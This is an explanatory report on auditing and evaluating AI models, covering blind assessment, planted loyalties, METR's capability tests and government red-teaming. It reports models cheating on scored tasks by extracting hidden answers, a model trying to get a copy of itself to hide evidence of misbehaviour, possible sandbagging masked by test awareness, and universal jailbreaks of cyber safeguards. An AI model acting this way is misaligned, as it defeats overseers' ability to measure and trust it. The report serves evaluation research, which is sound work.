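The auditor saw the behaviour in 8 of 20 audits of the altered small model (40%) and in 14 of 20 audits of the unaltered one. The 40% would look like a successful detection without that comparison, but it is no evidence of loyalty when the unaltered model showed the behaviour more often. In the invented example earlier, by contrast, even the informed evaluators were more likely to report a flawed system than a sound one. These audits did not distinguish the two models, and the difference between them could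 easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the alteration made the model safer.

Another control needs no second model. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audits of the medium model with the names of four other politicians. A model that merely gives in to extremists should do so for any of the names. With fixed questions, they detected a loyalty to the true favourite in 18% of answers and to the others in 4% to 8%. Petri's results also separated the favourite from the others on three of four scores. An outside evaluator could run this check even if the developer refused to share an earlier version of its model.

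An unaltered model is a good control only if it resembles the one under test. The sandbagging auditors had a harmless model for comparison, but it differed from most of the others in size and in how it responded to instructions. They also had a perfect match in Yew, but they didn't know it and judged the two copies by different standards. A developer could avoid both problems by supplying the model and a version from before the training in question, both under code names, so that the auditor assesses them without knowing which is which.

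### False alarms from the question itself

An auditor can cause false alarms without any briefing, by pressing a model too hard. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) put the same questions to AuditBench models, which have planted behaviours, and to an unaltered Llama model, under three sets of instructions. The most forceful set did not allow a model to deny having a goal. With those instructions, the AuditBench models confessed in about 22% of answers, compared with 4% and 7% under the other two sets.

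A separate AI auditor, which did not know what the researchers had planted, then read 50 answers at a time and had to describe the model's hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. For the unaltered model, it correctly found nothing in about half of its attempts under the milder instructions, but in only 8% under the forceful one. It usually reported a goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up because it had to say something. Forceful questioning therefore produced more true confessions but also more false ones, and only the unaltered model showed the increase in false ones.

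What an auditor reads beforehand also changes the rates it measures. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. When the auditors could read records of how the agent had behaved on an existing test of such cheating, the cheating scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and agent, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditors had only the abstract of the paper describing that test. The abstract contained nothing about the agent's own record, so it presumably helped by giving the auditors better ideas for scenarios.

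By contrast, a sample of real code, meant to make the scenarios more realistic, lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. For two other kinds of misbehaviour, neither the records nor the code had a consistent effect. A developer comparing two models by such scores should therefore give the auditors the same briefing for both.

### Finding an unknown problem and confirming a named one

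Taylor and Bloom distinguish two tasks that are both called auditing. In the game at Anthropic, auditors had to find an objective that could have been almost anything, a task Taylor and Bloom call "hypothesis selection". In the sandbagging game, the hypothesis was fixed in advance, and the auditors had to weigh the evidence for and against it.

In the AuditBench experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right hypothesis was much harder than checking it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool showed the auditing agent internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and never tested for cheating. Another model grew more excitable over the course of a conversation. The agent read summaries that described this, but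 reported flattery instead. A one-line hint from the developer would probably have solved each case.

The sandbagging auditors had their hint from the start and still failed. Auditors can easily confirm a named problem when it looks like nothing else, such as AuditBench's planted behaviour of defending the dignity of furniture. But sandbagging looks like an ordinary lack of ability, and a secret loyalty can look like poor safeguards. Naming such a problem helps auditors choose what to test, but they can judge how strong the evidence from a positive result is only by comparing it with results from models that don't have the problem.

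An auditor who hasn't been told the politician's name can try every possibility, but the number of audits grows quickly. With 200 possible politicians and 50 possible conditions, there are 10,000 combinations. Running 20 audits for each, as in Lamerton and Roger's study, would take 200,000 audits. If only 5% of the wrong combinations raised a false alarm, the auditor would have about 500 false leads to follow up. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical unless the auditor can first narrow the list.

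A hint gives auditors fewer possibilities to check, but it can also lead them to check the wrong ones. Some AuditBench agents received summaries of earlier automated tests on the same model, similar to the internal results a developer might share. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that unaided agents hardly ever raised. They found one planted behaviour, a tendency to defer to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for unaided agents, but they found another, a concern for animal welfare that led the model to withhold information, in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Overall, they succeeded slightly less often than unaided agents.

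Even access to a model's internals can help auditors more with problems they already know about. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four language models. Most of the benefit came from the first internal layer the detectors could read, and reading more layers did not always help with kinds of lie that were missing from their training.

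A developer can help auditors by sharing the training data, even without naming a suspect. Lamerton and Roger mixed the conversations that taught the loyalty into ordinary ones, then asked an AI monitor to rate 100 random samples for anything worrying, without mentioning politicians or loyalty. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven that the monitor rated most worrying were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, the monitor gave its top rating to three conversations, one of which was planted. The fixed questions had found nothing at that dilution, even when the auditors knew the politician's name. The method depends on the planted conversations looking suspicious, and a more careful attacker might use ones that don't.

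## What medicine, forensic science and weapons testing learned about blind assessment

Medical researchers have measured the effect of expectations on judgement in far larger samples than AI researchers have. In a clinical trial, an assessor who judges how patients have fared may see the improvement they hope for if they know which patients received the new treatment. Trials that blind their assessors may also be better run in other ways, so comparing them with unblinded trials can mislead. A few trials have avoided this problem by having both blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome in the same patients.

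### How much unblinded assessors exaggerate

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Every outcome was a yes or no, such as whether a wound had healed, and most required some judgement. For each trial, the researchers calculated one odds ratio from blinded assessors' judgements and another from unblinded assessors' judgements. The odds ratio was the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds of failure without it, so a lower number makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

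In a typical trial, changing the unblinded verdict on just 3% of patients would have removed this difference. Suppose 10 of 100 treated patients and 15 of 100 untreated patients still have an open wound, which gives an odds ratio of 0.63. If a hopeful assessor wrongly counts three of the treated patients' wounds as healed, the odds ratio falls by about a third, to 0.43.

A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered outcomes that assessors score on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 68%, though the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that in a third review by the group, on the time before an event occurs, unblinded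 assessors exaggerated the effect by about 27%.

Other evidence is less clear. The same paper pooled studies that compared different trials with one another, mixing objective and subjective outcomes, and found practically no effect of blinding assessors. A 2024 study of side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, covered 858 trials and also found no effect of blinding assessors, even for subjective outcomes. It did find an effect when patients or their clinicians knew the treatment. For the benefits of treatment, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) reports more confidence in comparisons within trials than in comparisons between them, which favours the findings of Hróbjartsson's group.

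The bias also varied greatly from trial to trial. In six of the 21 trials in the 2012 review, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones, and in one they probably leaned towards the older form of the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using their average as a correction factor. Someone reading an informed AI evaluator's report can't simply discount its findings by 36%, or even assume which way the bias runs.

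### Fingerprint examiners judge the same prints twice

The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues tested whether misleading information could make experts contradict themselves. In 2006, five experienced fingerprint examiners each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told each examiner that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, then asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one repeated the original verdict.

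Dror and Charlton then gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own past cases. For half of the pairs, the examiners also heard a story that pointed away from their earlier verdict, such as that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed four of their 24 judgements on these pairs, or 17%, a figure that *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites as an early demonstration of the effect. They also changed two of their 24 judgements on the pairs without a story. If the stories had made no difference, at least four of the six changes would still have fallen on the pairs with a story about a third of the time.

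The main criticism is that the samples were tiny and that examiners change their minds anyway. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* measured how often they do so under conditions meant to minimise bias. When researchers retested them after about seven months, 72 examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed verdicts became "inconclusive". So about one judgement in ten changes without any misleading story, which could explain much of the 17%.

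If examiners changed their verdicts one time in ten, at least four of five would do so only about once in 2,000 attempts, so that rate can't easily explain the first experiment. But the story those examiners were told was extreme, since it implied that a match was a famous mistake. The experiments are good evidence that a strong suggestion can overturn an expert's judgement, but we can't infer much from them about how often ordinary case information does so.

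Even true information can make an expert's verdict less useful. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a statistical analysis from 2023, models an examiner who declares a match when two prints are similar enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict examiner declares a match for 70% of prints from the same finger and 0.5% of prints from different fingers. A match is then 140 times as likely when the prints come from the same finger as when they don't. If the examiner hears of a confession and accepts less similarity, the rates rise to 84% and 2%, and a match is only 42 times as likely. The jury, which also hears about the confession, will count it twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint evidence. The fingerprint evidence also becomes a weaker check on a false confession.

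### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists can't always keep examiners ignorant, because some information about a case helps them do their work. Sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008, controls the order in which they receive it. For fingerprints, it works like this:

1. A colleague who will not compare the prints takes the case file and removes what the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession.
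2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone, marks its features and records how clear they are.
3. The examiner receives the suspect's print, compares the two and records a conclusion. Any revision of the earlier marks has to leave the originals visible.
4. Only then does the examiner receive further case information that may be relevant. The examiner records any change to the conclusion, with the reason for it.

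The second step matters because a smudged print is ambiguous, and an examiner who has already seen the suspect's clean print may find its features in the smudge. New information can still influence the final conclusion under this procedure, but a reviewer can see what the examiner thought beforehand and decide whether the information justified the change.

### Keeping contractors out of weapons tests

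The US military uses a different safeguard, which is to limit contractors' role in testing. Before a major weapon goes into full production, typical troops must try it in realistic conditions, a step called operational testing. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars employees of the company that built the weapon from helping to conduct this test. A contractor that helped develop, produce or test the weapon also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless its only role was testing for the government. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may not hire such contractors as advisers on the test without a written waiver, which the director can issue if there are enough safeguards for impartiality. The department's inspector general reviews each waiver.

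The ban on contractors' employees has an exception for people who will help operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. Excluding them would make the test less realistic. In Tomahawk missile tests, ships' crews operated the system and contractors maintained the equipment, as they do in actual operations.

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to keep people with a stake in a weapon from judging it, but the office had few staff and spent about 90% of its budget on outside help. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, described the result in *The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation's Controls Over Contractors* (1990). A Senate subcommittee found at a 1989 hearing that some contractors were assessing tests of weapons they had helped develop. Congress restricted this practice later that year, but the restrictions did not always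 prevent it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that an inspector general had found that three companies helped with both the development and the field testing of the Air Force's Milstar system, although their contracts should have ruled this out.

GAO's *Impact of DOD's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined the testing of 13 weapons. In tests of a radar upgrade for AWACS surveillance aircraft, the director's office insisted that military personnel learn to run the contractor's data-extraction systems, so that the contractor no longer handled the results. The office also made soldiers carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube, and the Army traced the fault to a badly designed wiring harness. These cases support independent and realistic testing in general, but they don't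 measure how much contractors would have biased the results, since nobody ran the same tests with and without them. GAO also found that a bad report from the office did not always keep a weapon out of production. The M1A2 tank went into full production although the office had judged it unsuitable.

A Defense Department advisory panel criticized the restrictions in 1993, complaining that the director's office was limiting contractors' participation even where the armed services considered it necessary. The department proposed changes the next year, but GAO opposed them because, it said, they addressed perceived rather than documented problems.

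Contractors do take part in developmental testing, which comes earlier and helps engineers find faults, trace their causes and check that the weapon meets its specifications. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) provides for contractors and government testers to look for cyber vulnerabilities together, starting with prototypes, because faults found early are cheaper to fix. Operational testers can use the results, but under the department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), they need a formal process for deciding which data are good enough for their purposes.

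So operational testers are independent without being blind. They can know a lot about the weapon, including what the contractor found wrong with it, but the contractor doesn't run the test or set the criteria for judging the results. An AI developer could likewise give evaluators its internal results without helping to choose the pass mark or score the answers. The exception for combat support would also carry over. If a developer's staff will monitor a system for misuse after release, a realistic test should include them, but engineers who step in only for the test would make the system's safeguards look better than they are.

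### Judging an output and searching for a flaw

The medical and forensic evidence applies most directly to AI when evaluators have to interpret existing material, such as when they decide whether a transcript shows deception or confusion. Given this evidence, the false alarms among auditors who suspected sandbagging were to be expected. Small errors matter here, as they do in trials, because the worst behaviours are often rare. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts clearly show deception and an auditor also counts five ambiguous ones, the reported rate rises by half.

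A blinded assessor in a clinical trial still examines every patient, and a fingerprint examiner who knows nothing about the case still has both prints. But an AI evaluator searching for an unknown flaw sees only the outputs that their own tests produce. Without a hint, they may never ask the question that reveals the flaw, and judging the other answers impartially won't make up for that. The medical evidence therefore supports withholding information from the people who judge outputs, but not from the people who decide what to test.

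In AI evaluation, an informed team could search for problems and pass its transcripts to separate graders who have read no briefing. The graders would also receive transcripts from a comparison model, with both models identified only by code names. Removing clues from the transcripts is the hard part, since a grader can infer what the team suspected from a question about one politician's secret supporters. Asking both models the same questions would at least give the graders the same clues about each.

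### How staged disclosure could work for an AI model

Evaluators could also adapt sequential unmasking to the search itself. The procedure below is inferred from forensic practice, and its ten-day timetable is only illustrative.

| Stage | What the evaluators receive | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | The model and the technical help needed to run it properly | Tests run, findings, and how sure they are of each |
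| Days 4–6 | Facts about training data, methods and safeguards | New findings, and changed verdicts with reasons |
| Days 7–9 | The developer's internal results and suspicions | New findings, and changed verdicts with reasons |
| Day 10 | Nothing new; unbriefed graders judge coded transcripts | Which findings the graders confirm |

Before testing begins, the developer would give all the information to a custodian who takes no part in the testing, so that the developer could not shape its briefing to explain away early findings. The custodian would release technical help at once, because a broken test harness can make a capable model look weak. At the end of each stage, it would keep a dated copy of the evaluators' conclusions that nobody could alter.

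Suppose that on day 2 the model gives an evasive answer about a file it has deleted, and the evaluators attribute this to clumsiness. On day 7, they learn that the developer has seen the model conceal mistakes. If they now call the same answer a lie, the briefing has changed their interpretation without adding evidence from their own tests. They might instead write 50 new tasks in which a file goes missing, and find that the model hides the loss in 30 while a comparison model does so in two. The briefing has then led them to new evidence, which the unbriefed graders can check. The published report should distinguish conclusions that changed through reinterpretation from those that changed because of new test results.

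The first stage also shows what the evaluators can find without the developer's list of concerns, and lets them pursue their own ideas before they see it. It has to come first because evaluators can't forget what they have been told. But it takes time, and it may produce little when the flaw is as narrow as the secret loyalties that auditors missed even with several hints. A developer could also quote a clean result from the first stage and leave out the later ones, so the contract should require the results of all stages to be published together.

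A team with only a week might do better to split its members into two groups than to split its time. Two members could work without the briefing throughout while the others use it from the start, provided the groups don't discuss their findings until both have recorded them. This saves time, but any difference between the groups' results could then reflect their members' skill as well as the briefing.

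## METR's capability tests with and without the developer's help

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested some commercial models with their developers' help and others without it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports, from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with a developer and three had no company involvement. No model appears in both groups, so readers can't tell directly from the list how much a developer's help changed a result. METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it free access to models. It mainly studies what a model can do on its own, because a model that could carry out AI research or copy itself to new computers without human help might be hard to control.

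### From the 2023 pilots to the GPT-5 checklist

METR's first tests, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, were informal. OpenAI provided several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The released model might therefore have succeeded at tasks that the early versions failed. METR could not fine-tune the model, and its confidentiality agreement gave it no right to publish what it found. METR later wrote that the tests were pilots and research collaborations, that nobody should call them audits, and that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

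By August 2025, when METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI was providing much more. It let METR examine the model's chain of thought and answered an "assurance checklist", which METR had written to check whether it could trust its results. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the reasoning made sandbagging look unlikely and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the review of the reasoning was misleading.

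The model's reasoning is more useful to evaluators when the developer gives assurances about how it trained the model. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, so that its reasoning looks innocent. An evaluator can't detect this by reading the reasoning, but the developer knows how it trained the model. A written assurance commits the developer to a definite statement that a leak or later investigation could show to be false, though it doesn't prove that the statement is true.

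Readers of METR's report could not weigh the answers for themselves. Lucas Sato of METR said in an online comment that METR had redacted details of the checklist and its specific language, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said the redactions had no effect on METR's conclusions. The exact language still matters because, for example, "we did not train on the reasoning" would be a stronger assurance than "we are not aware of having trained on it".

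In November 2025, METR built on the GPT-5 result to assess a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged the new model a low-risk improvement, partly because it involved no risky changes to the architecture or training incentives. Evaluators can't detect either kind of change from a model's answers, so they need the developer to explain what has changed before they can apply an old conclusion to a new model.

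### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, and the model may finish much sooner. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5.

To find the horizon, METR runs a model on many software tasks that people have also done, then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. One way to write the curve is:

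p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a b of 1 would succeed at 89% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The estimate is good only if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The next month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, but, as Lee points out, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

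In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the measure has little to do with real work. A program scores the tasks automatically, mistakes rarely have consequences for the model, and the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR's research partly supports the complaint about scoring. When it ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the code often passed the automatic checks but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer's help can't fix these problems, because they come from the design of the test. Automatic scoring also gives a model an opportunity to cheat.

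### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a time horizon, because the estimate depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, its trial submissions included code that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

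| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different horizons. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR drops those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With b set to 1, the formula above becomes h = t × p/(1 − p), which gives horizons of about 11, 32 and 64 hours respectively.

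None of the three ways of treating cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Dropping the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

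Cheating had a smaller effect on the estimate a few months earlier, when METR tested GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that removing the successes that came from cheating lowered that estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. For Sol, the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest.

### What OpenAI's help added to the Sol test

METR could send requests through an API to both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version without guardrails. Unlike in 2023, METR was therefore testing the model that OpenAI would release. The railfree version helps an evaluator tell whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused, though METR reported no separate results for that version.

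OpenAI also provided Sol's raw chain of thought. METR observed that Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Finally, OpenAI provided a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running coding agents, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

Although the time horizon was unusable, METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because a new model can depart from the trend, the conclusions depended heavily on OpenAI's scores.

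METR's view of Sol's behaviour depended even more on OpenAI. OpenAI had disclosed incidents from its own use of the model, including some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These disclosures reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse. METR credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, monitoring its internal use extensively, and sharing the incidents it found. METR could see for itself that OpenAI shared incidents, but it could not observe the training or the monitoring through an API.

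The incidents OpenAI caught also can't show how many it missed. METR wrote that a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR considered this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release test, without deep access to the company's systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, which METR could not have reached without OpenAI's help. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

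### How set-up advice corrects a score or flatters the developer

OpenAI's playbook gives an example of why evaluators need advice on harnesses. GPT-5.5 performed better on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness used compaction, which preserves the information a model needs during a long task. An evaluator who did not know this could conclude that GPT-5.5 was incapable of an attack that a criminal with a better harness could use it to carry out.

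The same advice can mislead when the purpose is to compare companies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's model completes 40% of tasks in a general-purpose harness and 60% in one the developer has tuned, while a rival's model completes 45% in the general-purpose harness. The tuned score puts the developer's model ahead, although the rival's might also have improved with tuning. OpenAI recommends that reports say when they are comparing separately optimised systems. For comparisons on equal terms, it recommends using the same harness throughout or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance.

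OpenAI has an interest in which harness evaluators choose. It asks evaluators who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own harness, and suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. There are decent reasons for both. Many users will run OpenAI's models in Codex, and evaluators can inspect the command-line version because it is open source. But a company is likely to develop its models and harness to work well together, and a rival's model may be less suited to that harness.

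A developer can also gain from a low score, if a high one would show that its model had crossed a danger threshold. To keep the score low, it could recommend a modest budget or not mention compaction. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI's playbook advises evaluators to describe such a result as a lower bound. A developer can usefully explain what a larger budget would achieve, but it shouldn't decide where the test stops, because it has too much at stake.

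An evaluator can guard against both kinds of bias by running its own harness and the recommended one, then publishing both scores. If advice raises a score from 40% to 60%, the first test underestimated the model, but readers can still compare the 40% with other models' scores in the same harness. Written guides like the one for Codex have another advantage over help from engineers, because an evaluator can follow a general guide without revealing the test questions.

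### Ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a different set of five tasks, with API access for ten business days (METR, 2026). METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. In one task, the model competed in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Another tested how well it judged conceptual arguments.

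Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reported that METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden jump. On long tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid, and METR thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

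Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that external testing was consistent with the company's own findings. Anthropic had found that the model was far from replacing its researchers, and its measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. "Consistent" is a rightly modest claim, because METR had not set out to check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment.

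Testing a model can help answer METR's first question, about what the model could do for research. API queries could not settle the second, which is about events inside Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR later studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

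METR has also changed its tests of models that are already public. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. With human judges, a model has no automatic scorer to fool, but the judges should work blind, as the best assessors in medical trials do.

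### DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies

The three tests with no company involvement covered models that two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had already released. In February 2025, *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found V3 as capable of acting on its own as the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and less capable than OpenAI's o1. In March, *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed R1 slightly above o1-preview, at about the level of the leading models of September 2024. METR ran both models on another company's servers. A third test, in June, included Alibaba's Qwen models and found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were roughly as capable as the leading models of late 2024.

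METR's tests of DeepSeek's models established a minimum for what the models could do, since a model that completes a task is capable of it. METR needed nobody's approval to publish the results. Because DeepSeek had released the models' weights, it could not withdraw METR's access to them, and anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests.

METR had no similar way to establish a maximum. For both V3 and R1, it found no significant evidence of autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models. But it had no engineer from DeepSeek to point out a missing setting like compaction, so better elicitation might have produced higher scores. The scores could also have been too high if the test tasks, or close copies of them, were in the training data, which the companies could have helped to check. METR also had no reports of incidents from the companies' own use, and no internal benchmark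 scores like those it had when its measurement of Sol failed.

This difference in help could affect comparisons between open and closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, based on METR's data, that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months and double their time horizon every 3.9 months. Suppose METR's tests, run without the developers' advice, put the open models' horizons a fifth below their true values. The true horizons would be 1.25 times as long as the measured ones. Open models take about 1.3 months to improve by that much, so nearly a third of the gap would be measurement error. METR uses a small set of harnesses for all the models it compares, which should limit this error, but only if those harnesses suit every model about equally well.

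### Technical faults that evaluators can't diagnose alone

A fault in the connection between the evaluator and the company's servers can also make a model score badly. The evaluator may notice that something is wrong but be unable to find the cause.

| Fault | What the evaluator sees | What the developer can provide |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model during the test | Scores change between days | A fixed version, with notice of any change |
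| A safeguard sends some requests to another model | Weak answers on one subject | A record of which model answered, or an exemption |
| A usage limit interrupts long runs | Unfinished tasks, which count as failures | A higher limit and a log of interrupted requests |
| A new interface rejects the harness's old settings | Tools that fail for no clear reason | Notes on the changes and an engineer to ask |
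| The server cuts off long answers | Work that stops before the end | The actual limit and a way to raise it |

Some of these risks are visible in the launch of Opus 5.5. According to Diario TI, Anthropic's safeguards could automatically pass some cybersecurity requests to a different model. An evaluator who didn't know that might average the scores of two models and attribute the result to one. Anthropic also changed how developers can force the model to use tools, changed the structure of some responses, and removed the option to turn off its thinking mode. It warned customers that these changes could break existing software, and they could break an evaluator's harness in the same way.

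Evaluators can catch some faults themselves, for instance by asking the model the same 50 questions every morning. If the score falls from 40 to 31 overnight, the cause may be a new model, a new filter or an overloaded server, and only the developer can check which.

Usage limits are easier to recognise, but the delays they cause can use up most of the time in a short test. At a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, a run of 100 million tokens would take nearly 17 hours. Ten such runs would share the limit, so they would take about a week even if the evaluator started them all together. That is half of the two weeks METR had with Opus 5.5.

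The developer may also keep changing the system until its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported, for example, that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. An evaluator in that position needs a list of the differences between the tested and released versions, and enough time to repeat the affected tests.

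### When the model recognises the test

A perfect score can be hard to interpret if the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI's playbook describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, which specialises in studying deceptive behaviour by AI. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or cancel its release, which would give it a reason to underperform on purpose. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two of the tests and scored 99.6% on a third.

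But in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of samples without the threat. GPT-5.5 may therefore have answered honestly because it suspected a test, and it might still underperform if it believed such a threat was real. Apollo could raise this doubt only because OpenAI had let it read the model's reasoning, as OpenAI has let METR do since GPT-5. The answers alone would have looked like strong evidence that the model does not sandbag.

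The true rate of suspicion may also be higher than 52%. METR's 2025 progress report describes an experiment in which models used clues to answer questions that were otherwise too hard. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used one. METR concluded that such monitoring is more reliable for complex reasoning than for simple reasoning. Planning an elaborate deception probably takes a lot of written reasoning, but a model may be able to recognise a familiar style of test immediately and never mention it.

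## Government institutes and developers test safeguards together

METR mostly tests what a model can do. Two government institutes, Britain's AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, help test whether a developer's safeguards stop people from misusing those abilities. By agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic, they attack the safeguards, report the weaknesses they find, and attack again after the developer fixes them. In this controlled red-teaming, the developer tells the attackers a great deal.

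OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the model family that includes Sol, describes several rounds of testing by AISI. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass safeguards on many forbidden requests without fresh effort for each. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its full hacking ability, and could carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

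### From the agreed target to the retest

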